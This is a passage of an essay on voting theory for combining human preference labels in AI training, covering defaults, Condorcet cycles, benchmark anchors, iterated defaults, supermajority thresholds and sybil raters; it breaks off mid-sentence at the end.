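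The proof takes any rule that satisfies the first three conditions and considers only the cases in which every rater ranks r last. The Pareto condition then prevents the rule from choosing r when anything else is available. The position of r is the same in every ranking and carries no information, so the rule is in effect choosing among the other options. There are at least three of these, raters can rank them in any way, and any set of them can be the menu. Arrow's theorem therefore applies, and one rater dictates the choice in all these cases. If that rater exchanged rankings with someone who has a different favourite, the choice could change, which would violate anonymity.

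With only two candidates, a majority vote between them could break a tie, so the problem would not arise. Adding more defaults does not help, because the raters might rank every default below all the other options. The theorem therefore covers any fixed list of defaults, as long as at least three other options remain.

In *Arrovian Aggregation in Economic Environments*, Fleurbaey, Suzumura and Tadenuma (2002) study ways of ranking divisions of goods among people with different tastes. They find that some additional information about people's preferences is enough to avoid a dictator but not to achieve anonymity. They achieve both by comparing each person's bundle of goods with a path of reference bundles that starts from nothing and contains steadily more of everything. In their setting, every bundle is exactly as good for its owner as some bundle on the path. A list of reference responses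 does not guarantee this, because raters could prefer a new response to everything on the list.

How much the theorem matters in practice depends on how often candidates tie for the highest total. With nine raters who never declare a tie, a viable candidate's margin is 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9. Any six viable candidates therefore include at least two with the same margin, though that margin may not be the highest. A very weak default, such as gibberish, makes a tie for first place more likely.

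A developer could make the third step fairer by drawing the order of raters at random for each prompt. Every rater would then have the same chance of coming first, and the rule would still meet the other conditions under any order. The theorem does not rule this out, because it covers only deterministic rules. But one rater's preference would still decide each tied prompt, and the model would learn from it as if it were the whole panel's.

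### Three layers

Some uses of preference labels need a ranking of all the responses, not just a winner. For such rankings, Campbell and Kelly (2000) find in *Information and preference aggregation* that even a small relaxation of Arrow's independence condition "opens a floodgate of possibilities" for rules without a dictator.

One of their results, which Le Breton and Weymark restate, applies directly to a default. Suppose that there are at least four options, that raters can submit any ranking without ties, that the rule respects unanimous preferences, and that its ordering of any two options depends only on how the raters rank those two and r. Then the rule must sort the options into three layers, with r alone in the middle one. Campbell and Kelly call this a three-layer gateau rule.

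Two lists of groups of raters determine the layers. A group on the first list can lift an option above r if all its members prefer the option to r. A group on the second list can push an option below r if all its members prefer r. Every lifting group must share at least one member with every pushing group, since otherwise the two could send the same option in opposite directions. If a group cannot lift an option, the raters outside that group must be able to push it down. With an odd number of raters, both requirements are met if each list consists of all the majorities. The top layer then consists of the viable candidates, so screening by majority vote is a special case of the three-layer rule. A dictatorship is another special case, in which each list consists of all the groups that contain one particular rater.

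The definition does not specify who orders the options inside a layer. The points rule orders most of them by their totals, then breaks ties by the numbers of negative votes and, if any ties remain, by the fixed order of raters. Other methods are possible, but all of them give some of the decisions to a single rater. Suppose exactly the same raters prefer each of three candidates to r. Comparisons with r cannot separate the three, so the rule can use only the raters' preferences among them, and by Arrow's theorem one rater must determine their order. This rater can be different for each such group of supporters. Individual raters therefore decide part of the order within layers, even if majorities decide which layer each candidate belongs to.

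This result doesn't identify every rule for choosing from menus. Le Breton and Weymark point out that if every rater prefers r to both x and y, the rule will choose neither, so the order of x and y never affects a choice. Many different rankings are therefore compatible with the same choices, and describing all the choice rules that meet Arrow's conditions with a fixed default remains, in their words, "a challenging problem".

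Later work extends the conflict with anonymity to a very weak condition called independence of some alternative. Campbell and Kelly introduced it, and Coban and Sanver describe it in *Social Choice without the Pareto Principle under Weak Independence*. It requires only that the order of any two options depend on the raters' preferences over some, but not all, of the options. With A, B, C and r, for example, the order of A and B could depend on where the raters put r, as long as it did not also depend on where they put C. In *Pareto, Anonymity, and Independence*, Campbell and Kelly prove that with four options and an even number of raters, even this condition is incompatible with anonymity and the Pareto condition if the rule must accept every possible ranking.

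Le Breton and Weymark conclude from the work on fixed options that either the conditions conflict or the rule has some dictatorial feature, and they do not consider restricting menus a promising way around Arrow's theorem. That seems too pessimistic for preference labels. The points rule is dictatorial only when it breaks ties, and a developer may well accept a fixed or random order of raters for that purpose. Consistency is also easier to give up if each prompt has only one menu.

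### Protecting a majority

Richelson started from a more modest aim than Arrow's. The Not Worse-Off Principle requires only that a vote not leave a majority worse off than under the status quo, r. Any rule that begins by screening satisfies it, since only a viable candidate can replace r. Choosing the option with the largest margin over r satisfies it even without screening, because a candidate that loses to r has a negative margin and r has a margin of zero.

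Richelson also proposed a Majority Improvement Principle, which, judging by its name, requires a rule to leave the status quo if a majority prefers some candidate to it. If so, choosing by margins satisfies the principle. The conservative rule violates it, because with the nine raters it keeps r although all three candidates beat r.

Both of the voting procedures Richelson studied satisfy these principles, as well as anonymity, independence and what he calls (m − 1) neutrality. This last property means that the rule treats all m options alike except the status quo. For a developer, it guarantees that a candidate gains nothing from its place in the list or from the model that wrote it, unless these influence the raters.

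The procedures also differ in that one produces a transitive (cycle-free) ranking and is easy for voters to use, while the other satisfies a Pareto condition for pairs of options. The 1987 impossibility theorem may explain why Richelson ended up with two procedures. With three or more candidates, an anonymous, independent rule has to give up either consistency or the Pareto condition.

The rule can protect a majority without protecting the minority. If it chooses B for the nine raters, two of them get the response they like least. Those two might be in the majority on another prompt, but the rule doesn't ensure this. If five raters want a joke in every answer and the other four can't stand jokes, the same four could lose on every prompt.

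A stricter rule would let each rater veto any option they consider worse than the status quo, r. *Non-deteriorating Choice Without Full Transitivity* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2007) studies choices that must be at least as good as a reference option. When the reference option is the status quo, game theorists call this requirement individual rationality, and in group decisions it means that nobody ends up worse off than before. Among the nine raters, three would veto A, two would veto B and four would veto C, so r would stay. This would protect the minority, but a panel with varied preferences would rarely change anything.

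The rule protects only a majority of the people on the panel. Suppose a developer has 16 candidates and 55 percent of the wider population prefer r to each of them. Each candidate still has about a 38 percent chance of beating r on a random panel of nine. If the results for different candidates were independent, at least one of the 16 would beat r more than 99.9 percent of the time. The true figure is probably lower because the same raters judge all 16. Even so, a developer who tries enough candidates on a small panel will often replace r with something that most people like less.

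### When everyone agrees

Some status-quo rules fail to respect unanimous preferences, which seems like a minimal requirement for a voting rule. The conservative rule fails worst. Suppose r is gibberish and all nine raters rank it last, but their order of A, B and C is unchanged. The three candidates still form a cycle, so the conservative rule keeps r, even though all nine raters would be better off if the developer picked one of the candidates at random.

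Choosing by margins alone fails in a milder way. Suppose the developer adds to the original rankings a copy of B with a typing error, which every rater ranks immediately below B. The same seven raters prefer the copy to r, so its margin is also 5. The copy and B tie for first place even though all nine raters prefer B to the copy, and a developer who broke the tie at random would train the model on the typing error half the time. The margin-over-status-quo rule has the same problem here because A, B and C still form a cycle, so the fallback applies.

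The remedy is to drop any tied option if every rater prefers the same other tied option to it, and to draw lots among the rest. Unlike the fixed order of raters, this keeps anonymity, but it sacrifices consistency. Suppose that B, its copy and a third response tie, that every rater prefers B to the copy, and that the raters are divided between the third response and each of the other two. The copy is dropped while B is available, but it can win if the developer withdraws B.

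Choosing by margin over r alone can also miss a Condorcet winner. If the developer withdraws C from the original example, A beats both B and r 6–3, so A is the Condorcet winner. But B has the larger margin over r, so this method chooses B. The margin-over-status-quo rule avoids this because it checks for a Condorcet winner before comparing margins. In *Voting Systems That Combine Approval and Preference*, Brams and Sanver (2006) propose a very similar method, preference approval voting, in which voters rank the candidates and mark the ones they approve of. If several candidates have majority approval, the one that beats the others wins, and if they form a cycle, the most approved of them wins. If "approve" means "prefer to r", this method differs from the margin-over-status-quo rule only when no candidate has majority approval. Preference approval voting then elects the most approved candidate,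 whereas a status-quo rule would keep r.

Looking for a Condorcet winner first also makes the rule's choices inconsistent across menus. The margin-over-status-quo rule chooses B when C is available and A when C is removed, even though C is not chosen in either case. No fallback can prevent this kind of inconsistency. A rule that always picks Condorcet winners must choose A from the menu of A, B and r, B from the menu of B, C and r, and C from the menu of C, A and r. Whatever it chooses when all four options are available, that choice will be inconsistent with its choice from at least one of the smaller menus.

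### Raters who contradict themselves

If each rater's labels are consistent, margins can never reverse a unanimous preference, though they can turn it into a tie. Suppose every rater prefers x to y. Any rater who prefers y to r must prefer x to r. Therefore x has at least as many supporters against r as y has, and at most as many opponents, so its margin cannot be smaller. Approval ballots need a similar assumption, stated in the lecture slides *Voting Theory and Fair Division*, that a voter who approves of one candidate but not another ranks the first above the second.

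Raters who contradict themselves remove this protection. Suppose all nine raters say that x is better than y, but three of them also say that y is better than r and that r is better than x. Of the six consistent raters, four prefer both x and y to r, and two prefer r to both. The results are:

| Pair | For the first | For the second |
|---|---|---|
| x against y | 9 | 0 |
| x against r | 4 | 5 |
| y against r | 7 | 2 |

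The screening removes x, leaving y as the only viable candidate. The conservative rule and the margin-over-status-quo rule therefore select y, and so does a rule that uses only margins, even though every rater chose x over y in a direct comparison.

If a rule looks only at margins over the status quo r, a single rater with circular preferences can make it choose a candidate that loses to another. Suppose x beats y overall, eight of nine raters prefer both x and y to r, and the ninth prefers x to y, y to r, and r to x. Then y has a margin of 9 over r and x has a margin of 7, so a rule that looks only at margins would choose y. The margin-over-status-quo rule would still choose x, because both candidates are viable and x beats y.

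The professional designers who compared AI-generated images gave no circular labels, so a panel like theirs would keep the protection. The survey evidence on questions of value is less encouraging. The protection can also fail with consistent raters if the developer sends different pairs to different people. The raters who unanimously prefer x to y may then not be the ones who compare x and y with r, so their preference doesn't limit the margins in those comparisons. This is another reason to have the same panel label all three pairs.

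### Which guarantees to give up

The table below compares five rules, assuming an odd number of consistent raters who never declare a tie. "Margins alone" means choosing the option with the largest margin over r, and the points rule is the one that Gibbard, Hylland and Weymark constructed. The last column shows the margin-over-status-quo rule with the remedy for unanimous preferences among tied options. The developer settles any remaining ties by lot, except under the points rule, which has its own tie-breaker.

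| Guarantee | Conservative | Margins alone | Points rule | Margin over status quo | Margin over status quo, with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never picks an option that loses to the default | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Replaces the default if any candidate is viable | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Picks the Condorcet winner if there is one | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Never picks an option if every rater prefers another | No | No, in ties | Yes | No, in ties | Yes |
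| Gives consistent choices when the menu shrinks | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Treats all raters alike | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Treats all candidates alike | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The rule in the last column lacks only consistency. Whether that matters depends on where the candidates come from. If several teams submit responses, one team could change the winner by adding a response that cannot win, as C changes the winner from A to B. Ordinary elections have a similar weakness. Le Breton and Weymark describe a theorem by Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton on single-winner elections with at least three potential candidates. Suppose the result depends only on how voters rank the candidates who stand, and a candidate whom every voter ranks first always wins. Then a losing candidate can sometimes change the winner by withdrawing, unless one voter effectively decides every large election.

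If the developer samples all the candidates from one model, nobody is trying to manipulate the result, but chance can have the same effect. Two prompts could have the same A, B, r and raters, yet the model would learn to give A on one and B on the other because only one sample happened to include C. Using margins alone would give B both times, against the wishes of the six raters who prefer A.

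## How the choice of default changes the winner

Changing the default can also change the winner. In the nine-rater example, r was a vague reply that lost to A, B and C. Suppose the developer uses some other reply as the default, while the raters' opinions of the candidates stay the same: four rank them A, B, C, three rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B. The candidates still form a cycle, but the result now depends on where r falls in each ranking. Here are three possibilities:

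| Default | Four raters | Three raters | Two raters | A's margin over r | B's margin over r | C's margin over r | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A, r, B, C | B, r, C, A | C, A, r, B | +3 | −3 | −5 | A |
| Second | A, B, r, C | B, r, C, A | C, r, A, B | −1 | +5 | −5 | B |
| Third | A, r, B, C | B, C, r, A | C, A, r, B | +3 | −3 | +1 | C |

With the first default, only A is viable, so A wins. With the second, only B is viable, so B wins. With the third, both A and C beat r, and C wins because it beats A 5–4, even though A has the larger margin over r. The conservative rule and the margin-over-status-quo rule agree in all three cases because neither uses its fallback.

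In a cycle of three, each option loses to exactly one other, so someone can make their favourite win by choosing a default that removes the option that beats it. For A to win, the default has to beat C, which beats A, but lose to A itself. It doesn't matter whether B survives, since A beats it. For B to win, the default has to remove A, and for C to win, it has to remove B.

A copy of one of the candidates can serve as such a default. If r is a copy of B, then A beats it 6–3, C loses to it 7–2, and B ties with it, so A wins. Similarly, a copy of C makes B win, and a copy of A makes C win. Whoever sets the default needs to know only the direction of the cycle. This works only on cycles, though. A candidate that beats all the others also beats a copy of any of them, and only a default that at least ties with it can stop it from winning.

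If the raters in each group all put r in the same place, r has four possible places in each group's ranking, which makes 64 combinations. In 17 of them, no candidate beats r. In 30, one or two candidates are viable, which breaks the cycle, and A, B and C win ten times each. In the remaining 17, all three candidates beat r and the fallback applies. B has the largest margin in four of these, A in three and C in two, and at least two candidates tie for it in the other eight. The default can therefore decide the winner even when it eliminates no candidates. These counts are not probabilities, because a real default is more likely to land in some places than in others.

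*A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) reports that, within a range of circumstances, it appears possible to control a group's decision by controlling only its agenda. A developer could similarly decide every three-way cycle by choosing the default for each prompt after seeing how raters ranked the candidates. Committing in advance to one source of defaults for all prompts would remove most of this power, although the default would still settle cycles.

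### Very weak and very strong defaults

At one extreme, every rater ranks the default r last, as with the gibberish in earlier examples. Each of the three candidates then beats r 9–0, so the default doesn't settle the cycle, and Arrow's theorem applies again.

At the other extreme, every rater ranks r first. No candidate is viable, so r stays and the raters' opinions of A, B and C have no effect. This is a good result if r really is better than the candidates, but the developer will have paid for labels that didn't change the outcome.

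A default helps most in settling a cycle when some candidates beat it and others don't. Almost any candidate can replace a weak default, which can benefit whoever writes the candidates.

### What a proposer gains from a worse fallback

In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) analysed votes in which an official proposes a budget and voters can only accept it or fall back on the status quo. They assume the official wants the largest possible budget and knows what voters want. Their main result is that a worse fallback never lowers the budget the official can get approved, and often raises it.

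Suppose three voters would ideally spend 40, 50 and 70 million, and each prefers whichever budget is closer to their ideal. As in the paper, an indifferent voter votes yes.

| Budget if the proposal fails | Largest budget that passes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 20 | 80 |
| 40 | 60 |
| 50 | 50 |

If the fallback is zero, the middle voter finds 100 million no worse than nothing, since both are 50 million from that voter's ideal. The middle voter and the one who wants 70 million therefore approve it, even though all three voters would prefer 70 million, which isn't on the ballot. Once the fallback reaches 50 million, the official can't get any increase approved.

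Oregon provides a test of this theory. Its school districts needed voters' approval for their operating budgets, and before 1987 the spending level that applied after a rejection was often zero or very low. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" raised that level to at least the previous year's spending. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter?*, found that this made districts much less able to win approval of relatively large budgets by using the fallback as a threat. Romer and Rosenthal had already warned that reviewing government programmes from a base of zero, which reformers proposed as a way to cut waste, might strengthen the agencies instead.

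A developer who supplies both the default and the only candidate is in the same position as the official. Suppose a company earns more when conversations last longer. It could propose a response that needlessly prolongs the conversation, and choose a default so poor that most raters accept the proposal. The labels would correctly record that a majority prefers the proposal to the default, and the rule would satisfy Richelson's principle that a vote should not leave a majority worse off.

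Competition between candidates is the main protection against this. In the budget example, all three voters prefer 50 million to 100 million, so adding 50 million to the ballot would defeat the larger proposal. A status-quo rule compares the viable candidates with one another, but only those on the list. Sampling 16 candidates from one model may not help much if the company has trained that model to prolong conversations.

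However, a better default can remove the strongest candidate and let a weaker one win. Romer and Rosenthal describe three voters deciding whether to replace a bridge and how much to spend on the new one. If the old bridge is poor, the middle voter's preferred level of spending beats every alternative. If the old bridge is somewhat better, the other two voters both prefer keeping it to the middle voter's choice, but majorities still prefer certain other new bridges to the old one, so the majorities form a cycle. A status-quo rule would break this cycle by discarding the middle voter's choice, even though it beats all the other new bridges. If the old bridge is better still, it beats every replacement.

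### Ranking models against an anchor

Most of the data on how a default affects results come from a different task, ranking AI models. Popular benchmarks such as AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard compare every model with one fixed model, known as the baseline or anchor. For each prompt, an AI judge compares the model's response with the anchor's, and the benchmark ranks models by their win rate. This is much like choosing by margins alone, with hundreds of prompts in place of the nine raters.

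Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used each of 20 AlpacaEval models in turn as the baseline, which gave 20 rankings. Only 20 percent of the models held the same position in all of them. This test is strict, since a model fails it by moving one place in one ranking. But even when the rankings were compared two at a time, only 61 percent of the models, on average, held the same position in both.

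The judge's preferences may form cycles. Xu and colleagues looked for inconsistent preferences on individual prompts, using four sets of three models. They found them on 4.0 to 8.5 percent of prompts with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, most often when all three models were similar in strength, and on 20.9 to 22.9 percent with the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo. These rates include near-ties, such as when the judge rates A equal to B and B equal to C but prefers A to C. When the researchers stopped treating close results as ties, the rates fell to between 0.25 and 2.9 percent across both judges.

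Over the whole benchmark, the researchers found no strict cycle among the 20 models when GPT-4-Turbo judged each pair of responses in both orders, twice per order. When they used one judgment per pair, with the responses in random order, a cycle appeared: Qwen1.5-72B-Chat beat Yi-34B-Chat, which beat Claude 3 Opus, which beat Qwen1.5-72B-Chat. So at least some cycles between models come from careless measurement.

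The rankings changed with the baseline even when the models' overall results contained no cycle, so such cycles cannot be the explanation. Xu and colleagues point to a milder inconsistency among the sizes of the win rates. For example, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o were level against each other, but GPT-4o won 68 percent of its comparisons with Claude 3 Opus while GPT-4-Turbo won 72 percent. The nine raters show that this kind of inconsistency can matter even when each rater is consistent. With C withdrawn, no cycle remains, yet B has the larger margin over the original default and A has the larger margin over the first default in the table above.

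As a remedy, Xu and colleagues compared every model with every other and fit Bradley–Terry scores to the results. They checked the ranking against Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes. With a correction for the judge's preference for long answers, Kendall's correlation, a measure of agreement between rankings, rose from 82.1 to 86.3 percent. For 20 models, that means disagreeing with the human ranking on 13 of the 190 pairs instead of 17, a modest gain for so many extra comparisons. A schedule with fewer comparisons, which matches each new model with a few opponents of similar strength, did nearly as well.

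An anchor can also mislead because, as Don-Yehiya and colleagues found, many comparisons with a very strong or very weak one don't separate the candidates. Suppose that k of n candidates beat the anchor on some prompt. If the judge records only wins and losses, the anchor separates a pair only when one member wins and the other loses, so it separates

k(n − k)

pairs out of n(n − 1)/2. With 16 candidates, that is 64 of 120 pairs if half of them beat the anchor, 15 if all but one do, and none if all do.

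With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, o3 Mini was the most informative anchor, separating two models in 61 percent of comparisons, compared with 45 percent for o3. The share can go well above half because the judges also distinguished clear wins from slight ones. Anchors of middling strength produced the rankings that best matched the full comparison, which took 866,250 judgments across the five judges. The match was worse for stronger and weaker anchors.

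The evidence is firmer for strong anchors than for weak ones. o3 was the worst anchor under all five judges. Llama 4 Maverick, the weak anchor in the DeepSeek-V3 results, was also near the bottom under two other judges, but it did better than average under the remaining two. Those two may have rated its responses higher, in which case it was not a weak anchor for them.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also compared the effect of the anchor with that of the judge. Replacing the worst anchor with the best raised the correlation with the human ranking by 0.18 to 0.31, depending on the judge, while replacing the worst judge with the best raised it by 0.18 when every pair of models was compared. This comparison somewhat favours the anchors, because there were 22 anchors and only five judges, and the best and worst of a larger group are usually further apart. Still, developers put a lot of work into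 choosing judges and often don't question the choice of anchor.

They recommend avoiding anchors when there are only three models, because comparing all three pairs takes no more work than comparing each model with a fourth. For longer lists, they suggest choosing a mid-strength anchor and testing it on a small sample first. In their data, ten prompts were enough to identify the least informative anchors.

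### From models to responses

The arithmetic of separation also applies when human raters choose between responses, because it depends only on how many candidates beat the default, r. A panel of nine raters has one advantage over a single judge, which is that it can produce margins of different sizes. But when nearly everyone prefers every candidate to r, the margins are all close to the maximum and the advantage disappears. A developer can check for this cheaply by having raters compare r with the candidates on a few dozen prompts before paying for the full set of labels.

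Developers also use anchors to score individual responses during training. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) rewarded each new response according to how many anchor responses it beat, with a fixed model supplying the anchors and an AI model judging each comparison. In one set of runs, the trained model scored 39.4 percent on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 38.7 percent when training compared new responses with one another and 35.8 percent when the reward was the estimated probability of beating a single reference response. The single-reference run differed in both the number of opponents and the scoring method, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of having several anchors. In a separate test, adding anchors helped, but most of the gain came from the first 8 or 16, and performance levelled off or fell slightly at 256.

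Using several anchors reduces the influence of any one of them, but it doesn't necessarily save work. Comparing 16 responses with eight anchors takes 128 judgments, while comparing the 16 with one another takes 120. A response that beats five of the eight anchors scores well, but if the default isn't one of those anchors, the score doesn't show whether replacing the default with that response would be an improvement.

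Other findings from model evaluation don't carry over, partly because a benchmark averages over hundreds of prompts. Don-Yehiya and colleagues accept that their judges may be inconsistent on individual prompts and rely on the averages to smooth this out. A developer choosing a response to one prompt has no such average. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four AI judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. When the judges rated coherence, only 0.8 to 4.1 percent of triples formed a cycle. But eight summaries make 56 triples, and 33 to 67 percent of documents had at least one cycle, depending on the judge and the criterion. On the worst document for one judge, 30 percent of the triples were cycles, more than the 25 percent expected from random choices. Some documents with cycles may still have a Condorcet winner.

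For the same reason, a middling model isn't a middling default on every prompt. It may give an excellent answer to one prompt and a useless answer to the next. The screening would then remove every candidate on the first prompt and none on the second, even if the model looks like an ideal default on average.

An AI judge is also a poor substitute for a panel of people who disagree. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) reports a strict-cycle rate of 0.0 percent for each of six AI judges on both school reading texts and student essays, with each pair judged in both orders. Most of the inconsistencies involved ties between texts of similar quality. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports cycles in at most 1.7 percent of the triples on which a judge gave a clear verdict. However, reversing the order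 of two summaries changed the verdict on 24 to 53 percent of pairs, which left few triples to check, only 117 to 161 of 800 in the worst cases.

These rates are low because each judge is in effect a single rater whose choices mostly follow one ranking. Cycles can be much more common when different points of view are combined. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treats performance measures as the voters, including accuracy, running time and output length, and looks for cycles in which each model beats the next on two of three measures. It finds at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a test of knowledge. The search covered every set of three from six measures, so it had many chances to find one, and human raters probably disagree less than accuracy and running time do. Even so, the professional designers who compared images produced cycles as a group, although each was consistent. A developer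 who used one AI judge to estimate how often a human panel produces cycles would probably get too low a figure, and so underestimate how often the default decides the winner.

The best choice of default also depends on the purpose of the comparison. A benchmark has to rank all the models, so an anchor in the middle is useful. A status-quo rule only has to find one response. A default in the middle would screen out about half the candidates, which is no loss if they are the worse half, but the developer would still have to tell the best responses apart. Don-Yehiya and colleagues note that the best anchor for a group of strong models is itself strong. By the same logic, a default almost as good as the best candidates would separate them most clearly, but it would also be more likely to beat them all and stay in place. A weaker default, as a base model's output may well be, would be less likely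 to beat them all but would separate the best ones less clearly.

Evaluators can also measure whether an anchor is good. Don-Yehiya and colleagues do this by treating the ranking from all the pairwise comparisons as correct and counting an anchor's departures from it as errors. But in a Condorcet cycle, the pairwise comparisons don't supply a correct ranking. The three defaults at the start of this section give three different winners, and more labels from the same nine raters would not show that one of those defaults is right. The developer therefore needs some other reason for choosing a default, and the most obvious is that r is what the model would say if training changed nothing.

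## What happens when the default is updated after each round

What a model would say without further training changes every time a developer trains it. If the developer always uses the current model's response as the default, the winner of one round becomes the option that candidates must beat in the next. Suppose the same nine raters vote in every round, and A, B, C and the original default r all stay available. The margin-over-status-quo rule then produces this sequence:

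| Round | Default | Candidates that beat it | New default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | r | A (6–3), B (7–2), C (5–4) | B |
| 2 | B | A (6–3) | A |
| 3 | A | C (5–4) | C |
| 4 | C | B (7–2) | B |

Round 5 repeats round 2, so the sequence never ends. The default resolves the cycle within each round, but updating the default makes the cycle reappear across rounds.

The conservative rule stays at r forever because it faces the same three-way cycle in every round. This stability depends on starting at r. If the developer had started from A, only one candidate would be viable in each round, so the fallback would never apply and the conservative rule would go round the same cycle.

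A majority supports each change in the table, but after three changes the default is the original response again. The result can be worse if the list of candidates varies. Let E be a copy of A with a typing error, which every rater ranks immediately below A. If A is the first default, C replaces it 5–4, and then B replaces C 7–2. If the next list includes E but not A, E replaces B 6–3. A majority supported each of these changes, yet all nine raters prefer A to E.

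### Where the sequence ends

Richelson examined repeated use of one of his two voting procedures and found that the results were "heavily influenced by the starting point". The process was not guaranteed to reach the small sets of strong options that other methods select.

Choosing by margins alone can make the default cycle forever without reaching the Condorcet winner. Suppose nine raters split into three equal groups, which rank three responses x, y, z; y, z, x; and z, x, y. Then x beats y, y beats z, and z beats x, each by 6–3. Now add a response W, which five raters put first and the other four put last, so that it beats every other response 5–4. If the default starts at x, it moves to z, which has the largest margin over x, then to y, and then back to x. It never reaches W, the Condorcet winner, though it would have stayed at W if it had started there. The margin-over-status-quo rule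 avoids this particular failure by choosing W in the first round.

Shapiro and Talmon define a "democratic action plan" as a sequence of states in which each state wins or ties the vote held when the previous one is in force. They recommend reviewing the plan at every step and perhaps computing only a few steps ahead, since people may not be able to predict what they will want in a very different situation. They also show that a plan need not converge, even with a single voter, because their model lets preferences depend on the current state. For example, a voter who wants to move from a to b, then from b to c, and then from c back to a will never settle.

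In one of their narrower models, a voter supports a change only if the gain exceeds the cost of making it. A single consistent voter would therefore not complete the circle, because the gains and losses around it cancel and only the costs remain. Majorities still can if the costs are small. In the nine-rater example, though, the process would stop at A if just one of the five raters who prefer C to A decided that the difference was not worth a change.

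Raters who look ahead may also stop the cycle. *Stability of Decision Systems* (1980) considers voters who prefer b to a but refuse to vote for b because a majority would then replace it with something worse than a. Two of the nine raters would refuse to replace A with C because B would then replace C, and they rank B last. Similar reasoning would keep B or C as the default, and it would also keep r, even though each of the three candidates beats r. Raters who see one pair at a time, without knowing what the developer will do next, are unlikely to reason this way.

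Another way to end the sequence is to never readmit a response that has lost to a default. Shapiro and Talmon's Iterated Approval Voting does this, which is why it stopped at A when it started from r. But it would stop at C if it started from A, and at B if it started from C.

### Requiring more than a majority

A developer can instead demand more votes for a change. The argument for this is short. Consider a cycle of k options, each of which replaces the one before. A consistent rater can agree with at most k − 1 of the k replacements, because agreeing with all of them would mean having circular preferences. With n raters, the replacements therefore receive at most n(k − 1) votes in total, and at least one of them gets no more than a share of

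(k − 1)/k

A cycle of three breaks if every change of default needs more than two-thirds of the votes. Each rater's ranking can support at most two of the three replacements, so at least one replacement gets no more than two-thirds of the votes and fails. In the nine-rater example, the three majorities have 6, 7 and 5 votes, a total of 18, which is the maximum of 9 × 2.

No lower threshold works in every case. If k equal groups hold the same ranking, except that each group's is shifted one place from the previous group's, every replacement gets exactly (k − 1)/k of the votes. The balanced panel above, with its three 6–3 majorities, is an example with k = 3.

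With a threshold of 60 percent, a change needs six of the nine votes. Starting from r, only A and B pass the screening. A beats B 6–3 and becomes the new default. C gets only five votes against A, so the process stops. The table shows where it ends for other thresholds and starting points.

| Votes needed | From r | From A | From B | From C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Never ends | Never ends | Never ends | Never ends |
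| 6 | A | A | A | A |
| 7 | B | A | B | B |
| 8 | r | A | B | C |

Requiring six votes to replace the default happens to work best here, because every starting point leads to A. But it would not break the balanced cycle. Requiring seven would break that cycle and rule out any cycle of three or four options, but the result here would depend on where the process starts. If eight votes are required, the default never changes in this example. A developer with 16 candidates and a default would have to require all nine votes to exclude every cycle.

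The proof also assumes that the same raters vote in every round and don't change their minds. If 55 percent of a large population prefer A to C, a new panel of nine will give C at least six votes about 17 percent of the time. Over ten rounds with new panels, the chance of this happening at least once is about 84 percent. No threshold would prevent the changes in Shapiro and Talmon's single-voter example, because any change one voter makes is unanimous.

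### When 64 percent is enough

Lower thresholds are safe if people's preferences are similar enough. Caplin and Nalebuff (1988), in *On 64%-Majority Rule*, prove that a 64 percent rule eliminates all cycles under two assumptions. In the simplest version, the first is that options and voters' ideals are points in a space with any number of dimensions, and each voter prefers the nearer of two options. The second is that the density of voters' ideals is concave, which means roughly that it has a single peak and no separate clusters.

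Suppose the status quo is the mean voter's ideal, which is the average of all the voters' ideals. A boundary halfway between it and any challenger separates the two options' supporters. Under the assumption about density, the side that contains the mean holds at least 1/e of the voters, or about 36.8 percent, so the challenger can get at most 63.2 percent. *Aggregation and Social Choice* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1991) extends the result for the mean voter to a much wider class of distributions, including the normal distribution.

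Preference labels may not meet these conditions. Raters who fall into separate camps over tone or politics violate the density assumption. The theorem also concerns large populations, while a panel of nine can split into three equal groups and produce a cycle in which every majority is 6–3.

Some results assume random preferences instead of a degree of agreement. MacIver (2017) estimates by simulation that the probability of a cycle falls to about one in a million at a threshold of 64 percent with three candidates and 61 percent with four, though the simulation was too coarse to measure such rare events precisely. Balasko and Crès, in *The Probability of Condorcet Cycles and Super-Majority Rules*, find that cycles become rare above about 53 percent. But Tovey (1997), in *Probabilities of preferences and cycles with super majority rules*, explains that this happens "for the disappointing reason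 that preferences are rare". When there are many options in this random model, the population splits almost evenly on nearly every pair, so hardly any option beats another by the margin needed to form a cycle.

The same inertia affects real panels. If 60 percent of the population prefer a candidate to the default, a random panel of nine gives it a simple majority about 73 percent of the time, but at least seven votes only 23 percent of the time. About half of the designers' comparisons of AI-generated images split three to two, so a rule requiring four votes out of five would have kept the default in those cases.

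But a higher threshold also makes accidental changes less likely. If a developer tries 16 candidates, each preferred to the default by only 45 percent of the population, the default is almost certain to be replaced under simple majority. Requiring seven votes instead of five would cut that risk to about 56 percent, again assuming independent results.

### Fake and duplicate raters

A narrow majority also makes it easy to cheat. One person might label under two accounts, or a company might enter accounts that always favour its own responses. Computer scientists call these fake or duplicate voters sybils. In the nine-rater example, a single sybil could account for C's 5–4 win over A, which keeps the cycle going.

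In *Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice*, Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon use the status quo as protection and require both safety and liveness. Safety means that sybils cannot change the status quo against the will of the genuine voters, and liveness means that the genuine voters can still change it despite the sybils. Safety is of little use without liveness, because a rule that always kept the status quo would be safe.

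Let σ be the sybils' share of all voters. In the worst case for safety, every sybil votes for the change. A change then has the support of more than half of the genuine voters only if its total share exceeds

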